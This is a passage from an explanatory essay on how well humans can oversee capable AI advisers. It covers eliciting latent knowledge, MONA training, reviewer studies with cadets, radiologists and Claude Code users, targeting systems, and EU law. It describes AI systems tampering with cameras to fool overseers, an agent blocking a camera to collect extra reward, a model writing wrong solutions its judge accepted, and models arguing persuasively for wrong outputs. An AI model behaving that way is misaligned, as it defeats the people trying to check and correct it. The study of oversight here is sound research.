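General Butler discovered that planners had left out fire damage, an error that belongs in the third row, where an expert with time can find mistakes. The case for any particular reply depends on the last row, so the recommendation as a whole is among the hardest to check.

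The president's veto is more useful against a false alarm than against a bad response to a real attack. If the radars detect nothing, she can refuse without any view about strategy. Once both kinds of sensor confirm the missiles, no instrument can show her which reply would end the war soonest. A superhuman adviser might well know more about that than anyone, but she could not confirm that it did.

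### The vault whose cameras lie

Even the visible results of a plan may be misleading. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses as its main example an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system operates so many doors, traps and other devices that people cannot follow its plans. Instead, people train it to predict what the vault's cameras will show after each plan, watch the predicted video, and choose a plan whose video ends with the diamond in place.

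Suppose a person chooses between plans for protecting a diamond by how the results look on camera. A plan can look good because it keeps thieves out, or because a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The person sees the same video either way. She can add more cameras, but a search through enough plans may find one that deceives those as well.

To predict the video correctly, the system may have to work out that the diamond has gone and that a picture is blocking the view. So people might train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward correct answers only in cases where they know the truth. Two very different ways of answering would then earn the same rewards:

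| What happens in the vault | Answer from what the system knows | Answer from what a person watching would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, cameras accurate | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, cameras accurate | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, cameras deceived | No | Yes |

If the training cases come only from the first two rows, people cannot tell which way of answering the system has learned. They could also stage some thefts that the cameras fail to show and train on those. But the system might then learn to report what a better-informed person would believe, and still give the wrong answer about a trick that nobody had thought to stage. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several remedies and found none that they expected to work in the worst case.

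The officers at NORAD in 1979 could check their screens by telephoning the radar stations. In the vault, the sensors themselves are wrong, so calling someone who reads them would not help. An official who judged the grid software by whether the control room's displays looked normal would have the same problem if the software's plan had also changed the displays.

The vault is a worst-case thought experiment, and it doesn't show that trained systems usually answer deceptively. But training does sometimes reward a convincing appearance over a good result. The mathematics model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to write wrong solutions that its judge accepted. They could compare those solutions with the correct answers, but the owner of the vault has only the video to check.

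### Keeping to steps a person can foresee

If people cannot trust results that a system may have arranged, they could judge each step before seeing its results. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method around this idea and called it MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system credit at each step for all the rewards that follow. In simplified form, the system learns to choose the step at time t that maximises:

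rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step. A step that disables a camera earns credit if disabling it leads to higher rewards later. Under MONA, the system instead learns to maximise:

rₜ + Aₜ

Aₜ is the overseer's approval of the step, based on how useful she expects it to be, not on what happens afterwards. The system plans only one step ahead and relies on the overseer to judge longer-term effects. Under this scheme, a step that disables a camera earns credit only if she thinks it is a good idea.

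In one experiment on the training method MONA, an agent moved boxes in a simulated room. It earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, although its designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera was supposed to end the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push more than one of the others into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended and didn't block the camera.

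The MONA agent earned less reward, but only because it gave up extra boxes its designers never wanted. In other tasks, the lost reward would come from something people do want. A strong chess program may give up a rook for an advantage that appears fifteen moves later. An overseer who could not see the point would disapprove, and a system trained by MONA would learn to keep the rook. A system trained the same way to restart a power grid would miss an excellent method that looked strange to its overseer.

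A system trained this way can still do better than its overseer, because she may recognise a good step she would never have thought of. How much better depends on how far her ability to recognise good steps exceeds her ability to invent them, which is what Christiano and Wentworth disagree about. MONA gives up little performance where Christiano is right, but a great deal where Wentworth is. The system can also still deceive her within a single step, for example by giving a misleading argument for it.

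For the grid official, advice limited in this way might be to disconnect one substation, check the result and then consider the next. She could roughly predict what each step would do, and a refusal would block only that step instead of the whole defence. But if the attack is spreading through forty substations at once, disconnecting them one at a time could be too slow to save the grid.

Competition makes it harder to accept worse performance in exchange for plans that people can follow. Suppose one supplier's software restores power in nine hours through steps that engineers can foresee, while another's does it in six hours by a method nobody can follow. A ministry with no rivals might accept three more hours without power. A company that loses customers for every extra hour probably would not, and neither would an army that expected its enemy to use the faster software. People would notice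 the extra three hours after every blackout, while the risk in the faster system may stay hidden for years. As systems improve, insisting on plans that people can foresee will probably mean giving up more performance.

Limits on what a system does may not last after its release either. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that AI built only to give advice is an unstable proposal, because somebody will ask it for the best action as a series of machine commands and then run them in a loop. A buyer in a hurry could turn the official's step-by-step adviser into an autonomous controller with very little code.

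Governments could remove the advantage by holding every supplier to the same rule, or rival countries could agree on one. Either approach would require a way to check compliance. An inspector could see from outside how many steps the software proposed, but would need access to the training records, and some assurance that they were complete, to tell whether its developers had rewarded it for foreseeable steps or for final results.

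## How often human reviewers catch errors in practice

Even when a recommendation is easy to check, the person with the veto may not check it, so the four positions also differ on how often reviewers catch errors in practice. If reviewers veto good recommendations about as often as bad ones, people who would follow whichever judge is better are right to distrust human review.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

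In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet judged ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, also aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

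When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. This does not mean the cadets caught the other 92% of errors, because Kahn and colleagues did not count cadets as following bad advice if they had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is hard to believe as it stands. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so the cadets would have rejected it nearly nine times in ten, although they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The figure must include many people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch, so nobody can use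 it to calculate how much more often cadets refused bad advice than good.

The public got 52% right in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to advice from a system that might know more, so some of what Kahn and colleagues call automation bias may have been sensible deference.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, though this label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a real command post if the claim about testing were true. But a supplier could exploit the same habit by exaggerating its testing.

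The experiment cannot show that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets also had three more years of exposure to AI than the public sample and had chosen a military career. They had little at stake in their answers, since the reward for finishing the survey was a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course. An officer approving a strike has far more reason to be careful, but may also be tired, frightened and under orders to hurry.

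### Approvals in Gaza and Iran

Evidence from real targeting is much thinner and is disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers had approved targets in Gaza from a list generated by an AI system called Lavender. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, officers mainly checked that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

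The Israeli military denied this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

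The two accounts place the fault differently. If officers had only 20 seconds, more time might have saved lives. If commanders had set a low standard of evidence, an officer could have studied a file for hours and still approved the strike because the evidence met the standard. And if officers did check only the target's sex, they could catch a woman wrongly listed as a fighter but would miss every male civilian.

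In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven system to speed up its targeting, which helped it attack thousands of targets in a short period. Maven has a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, but that figure does not measure how long officers spent on each target.

Staff numbers are a little more informative. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the corps handled as many targets, each person was responsible for a hundred times as many. Much of the old staff's work was presumably gathering and sorting information, which software can take over without weakening any check. But people who gather information also notice when something looks wrong, and twenty people have fewer chances to do so. None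 of these accounts reports how often officers refused bad targets compared with good ones, which is the most important number.

### When the adviser explains itself

A field experiment led by researchers at Harvard Business School suggests that review can get worse when the system gives reasons for its recommendations, a common proposal for helping reviewers. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to screen 48 proposals submitted to a competition for ideas on health equity. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the AI model GPT-4 for each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

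The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern matters of fact. On subjective criteria, where screeners had less to check a plausible rationale against, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave one. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

More agreement with the AI would be welcome if the AI was usually right, so Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with in-depth evaluations by experts. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both groups with AI help did better than people working alone. The rationales raised compliance but did not improve the decisions further.

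The newest version is less favourable to rationales. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, it finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Screeners who read a rationale were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, which is when an organisation wants its reviewers to use their veto. They also rejected more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced.

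Reviewers miss errors partly because a language model generates its rationale the same way it generates its recommendation. The rationale doesn't record how the model reached the recommendation, and it can be as fluent for a bad recommendation as for a good one. The experiment also used a model that is now several generations old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they also write more persuasively.

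*AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, cites one study in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct, but another found that explanations can reduce over-reliance in some situations. The second study weighed the effort of checking against its benefits, which suggests that explanations help when they make errors quicker to find, as a page number does for someone checking a quotation, and do harm when they only make the conclusion sound more convincing.

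Reviewers may not want explanations. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants made lending decisions using an AI system's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the system when explanations showed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations, which Chan describes as wilful ignorance. An organisation that pays its reviewers by results could therefore provide every explanation the law requires, and its reviewers might still not read them.

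Questioning the system directly is also risky. Harvard's D^3 Institute describes research in which professionals tried to validate an AI model's output and the model responded with arguments for accepting it. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to rebut those arguments may end up more confident in a wrong answer than if she had never asked.

### Radiologists and judges

Medical studies can better measure how well reviewers tell good advice from bad, because researchers can know the right answer and vary the advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, and the researchers had made some of these suggestions wrong.

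Dratsch and colleagues report how often the radiologists were right after a correct suggestion and after a wrong one. Anyone who was wrong after a correct suggestion must have rejected it, and anyone who was right after a wrong suggestion must have rejected that. Both rates of rejection follow from this:

| Radiologists | Rejected a wrong suggestion and chose correctly | Rejected a correct suggestion | Ratio |
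|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 |

The ratios are somewhat too low because they leave out radiologists who replaced a wrong category with a different wrong one. Even so, the inexperienced group did not do much better than someone who rejected suggestions at random, and the best group missed more than half of the errors. All the radiologists were qualified to read the images without help.

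Experience improved the ratio almost entirely because more experienced radiologists rejected a larger share of the wrong suggestions. This supports the common-sense view that knowledge makes a veto worth having. It also shows that a reviewer needs a lot of knowledge, since moderately experienced specialists did only slightly better than their junior colleagues.

People who can overrule a machine's advice do not always follow it. In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases and reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law at first changed how judges set bail but only slightly raised the number of people released. Over time, many judges went back to their old habits.

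The judges clearly kept their authority, so human review does not have to become automatic approval. But overriding the score is better than following it only if the judges did so in the right cases. Stevenson's study was designed to measure the law's effects and does not settle whether they did. The judges also had years of experience with bail decisions and an established way of making them, which an official facing a new kind of attack would lack.

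### Permission to run a command

An AI agent may need permission dozens of times in an afternoon, so the makers of these agents have collected far more data on approvals than any army or hospital. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

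Careful users would also approve most requests if nearly every command were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether people are paying attention. To test this, Anthropic had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

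Compared with the 3% of ordinary requests that users refuse, this suggests that reviewers are roughly 4.5 times as likely to veto a bad command as a good one. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different people and some of that 3% were bad commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer with this ratio does better than approving everything only when a dangerous command does over 220 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Deleting a company's database would easily do that much harm, but overwriting a draft would not.

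The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. If they still refused 3% of safe commands, they were by then only about 1.7 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one. Their review would then be worthwhile only if a dangerous command did at least about 600 times as much harm as a safe one did good.

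Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. People stopped six of the 116 that it let through. Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing human approval with its own product, so an independent team should repeat it. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic's earlier post claims less for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The post says that someone who now reviews every action carefully might be worse off relying on the classifier, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

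It is unclear how many people review that carefully. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission requests, giving up their veto because they found it a nuisance.

Claude Code users pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which shows that the same people who click through requests for single commands will stop and disagree about a whole approach. Some of those rejections may only reflect taste, so the figure does not show that people spot bad plans.

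### Whether more review can make things worse

Asking a person to approve more actions could let more dangerous ones through if the person's attention runs out. Turan (2026) illustrates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation based on 125 possible actions by a programming agent. A guard program scores each action for risk and either allows it or refers it to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no errors on the first 25 referrals. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each referral, to a minimum of 20%.

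The best policy for this reviewer is to send her 64% of the actions, which lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. If the guard sends her everything, 57% get through, because she is worn out by the time she sees many of them. An attacker could exploit her fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard refers 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attacker a 40% chance of success, but if it refers only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 to have any chance.

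Turan makes clear that this result comes from a model, not from observing people. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it was bound to find that too much review does harm. Even the estimate of how much reviewers disagree about which actions are risky comes from three AI personas.

Anthropic's testers provide some of the missing evidence, since they caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. But even when fresh they caught only about one in six, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. If real users are like these testers, giving them fewer requests would keep their review from getting worse, but they would still miss most dangerous commands.

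Rare errors are hard to catch even for alert people, who stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

This problem would be worse for people reviewing a very capable adviser, because its errors would be even rarer. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, similarly concludes that as an AI system becomes more reliable, motivating people to check it becomes harder and more expensive for an organisation. A reviewer who expects to find one error a year gains almost nothing by looking on any particular day.

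### Remedies for rubber-stamping

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's assessment. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that works this way. Once the reviewer has finished, the tool shows both assessments side by side, highlights where they differ and shows the passages that support its own.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including asking them to make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. An organisation that chooses software by staff preference will therefore probably choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

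In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, all participants answered before they saw any advice, and members of the public still switched to wrong advice 18% of the time. An independent first answer is therefore not enough to prevent these errors. Because no participants saw the advice first, the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done that way.

The grid official's first answer might be little better than a guess, and to form it independently of the software's summary she would need the raw logs or a summary from another source. If the ministry still recorded her answers, after a few hundred cases it could see how often she was right when she disagreed with the software, and so whether her disagreement should count for anything.

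People also have trouble combining their own judgement with an AI system's. Alex Moehring, a researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, says they fail to allow for the overlap between what they know and the information the system has already used. He suggests training systems to focus on information the person is not already using, which might make the system less accurate by itself but more useful to that person.

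Organisations can also plant errors, as Anthropic did in its study. Airports routinely insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect. The staff find something often enough to keep looking, and managers learn how much the staff miss. A ministry could insert an occasional bad plan into the grid software's recommendations, as long as approving it had no effect on the grid.

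Planting errors has a drawback. In further work, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who expect more targets mainly become more willing to say they see one, so they catch more real targets but also raise more false alarms. A reviewer who meets a planted error every week may therefore veto more good recommendations as well as more bad ones, and her employer needs to measure both kinds of veto.

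The simplest remedy is to limit the number of approvals. Anthropic's data support this, since its testers did better early in a session and its users object to plans far more often than to single commands. But if routine steps go ahead without review, the organisation depends on whatever separates them from the dangerous ones. If that is the adviser, it gains another kind of agenda control, because it decides which steps humans review.

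Gaube and colleagues distinguish reviewing single outputs in real time from what they call systemic oversight, in which developers examine many outputs over days or weeks and change the system if something is wrong. Systemic oversight suits errors that are invisible in a single case, such as a tendency to recommend blackouts slightly too often, but it comes too late for a decision that nobody can reverse.

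### What the law counts as a human decision

European law already distinguishes real review from a formality. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can generally ask for a human to intervene.

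A company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer's involvement must be more than a token gesture. She must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, which a lower court had accepted but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and the staff had not spoken to the drivers. The court concluded that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

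In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who held real authority as well as who held formal authority.

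Once Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies, developers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

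If each reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, adding a second reviewer would raise the share caught to only about 25%, even if their mistakes were unrelated. Two people reading the same screen late in the same shift would probably miss many of the same errors, so together they would catch less than that.

All of these rules cover whether the reviewer had the power, training and information to disagree, but none covers how often she catches an error. A company could meet every requirement with reviewers who do no better than the inexperienced radiologists, and a court would have no reason to look for their error rate. Requiring companies to test reviewers with planted errors and publish the results would be a more direct check, and airports show that it is practical.

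The laws also leave out many of the most serious decisions. The GDPR protects people whose personal data is processed, so it would not normally cover a household that loses power in a planned blackout. The AI Act treats some software for running electricity supplies as high-risk, possibly including the grid official's. It excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover a target list or a nuclear option.

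### Errors that reviewers could have found

Reviewers could have detected nearly all of the measured errors. Anyone who read Anthropic's planted commands could see that they were dangerous. The radiologists could see the whole image and were trained to read it. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the features that identified the aircraft were visible. In some of the harder rounds, one of those features was hidden, so cadets could not verify the advice.

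People have good reason to follow wrong advice when nothing shows that it is wrong, so doing so is not a bias. But a person advised by a system that outperforms every specialist would often be in this position. As Gaube and colleagues point out, catching errors depends on whether they are detectable. If a reviewer cannot tell bad recommendations from good ones, she will refuse both equally often, however rested and well trained she is.

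This could make a veto less useful as the adviser improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse. Suppose she refuses 80% of the bad recommendations whose faults she can see and 3% of all others, good or bad. If she can see the faults in 90% of the bad recommendations, she vetoes about 72% of them, 24 times the rate for good ones. If a later version makes fewer bad recommendations but she can see the faults in only 10% of them, she vetoes about 11%, less than four times the rate for good ones.

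Anthropic's figures hint that people are worst at finding the errors that remain after a good automated check. Its testers stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those that it missed. The second group included only six catches, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Like the debate experiments, these studies needed questions with known answers. To test reviewers on errors that nobody can yet detect, researchers could use a system with a better record than any human forecaster. They could give officials its recommendations that depend on events nobody can yet know, and note which ones the officials refuse. A year later, when the outcomes were known, the researchers could check whether the officials had refused the bad recommendations more often than the good ones.
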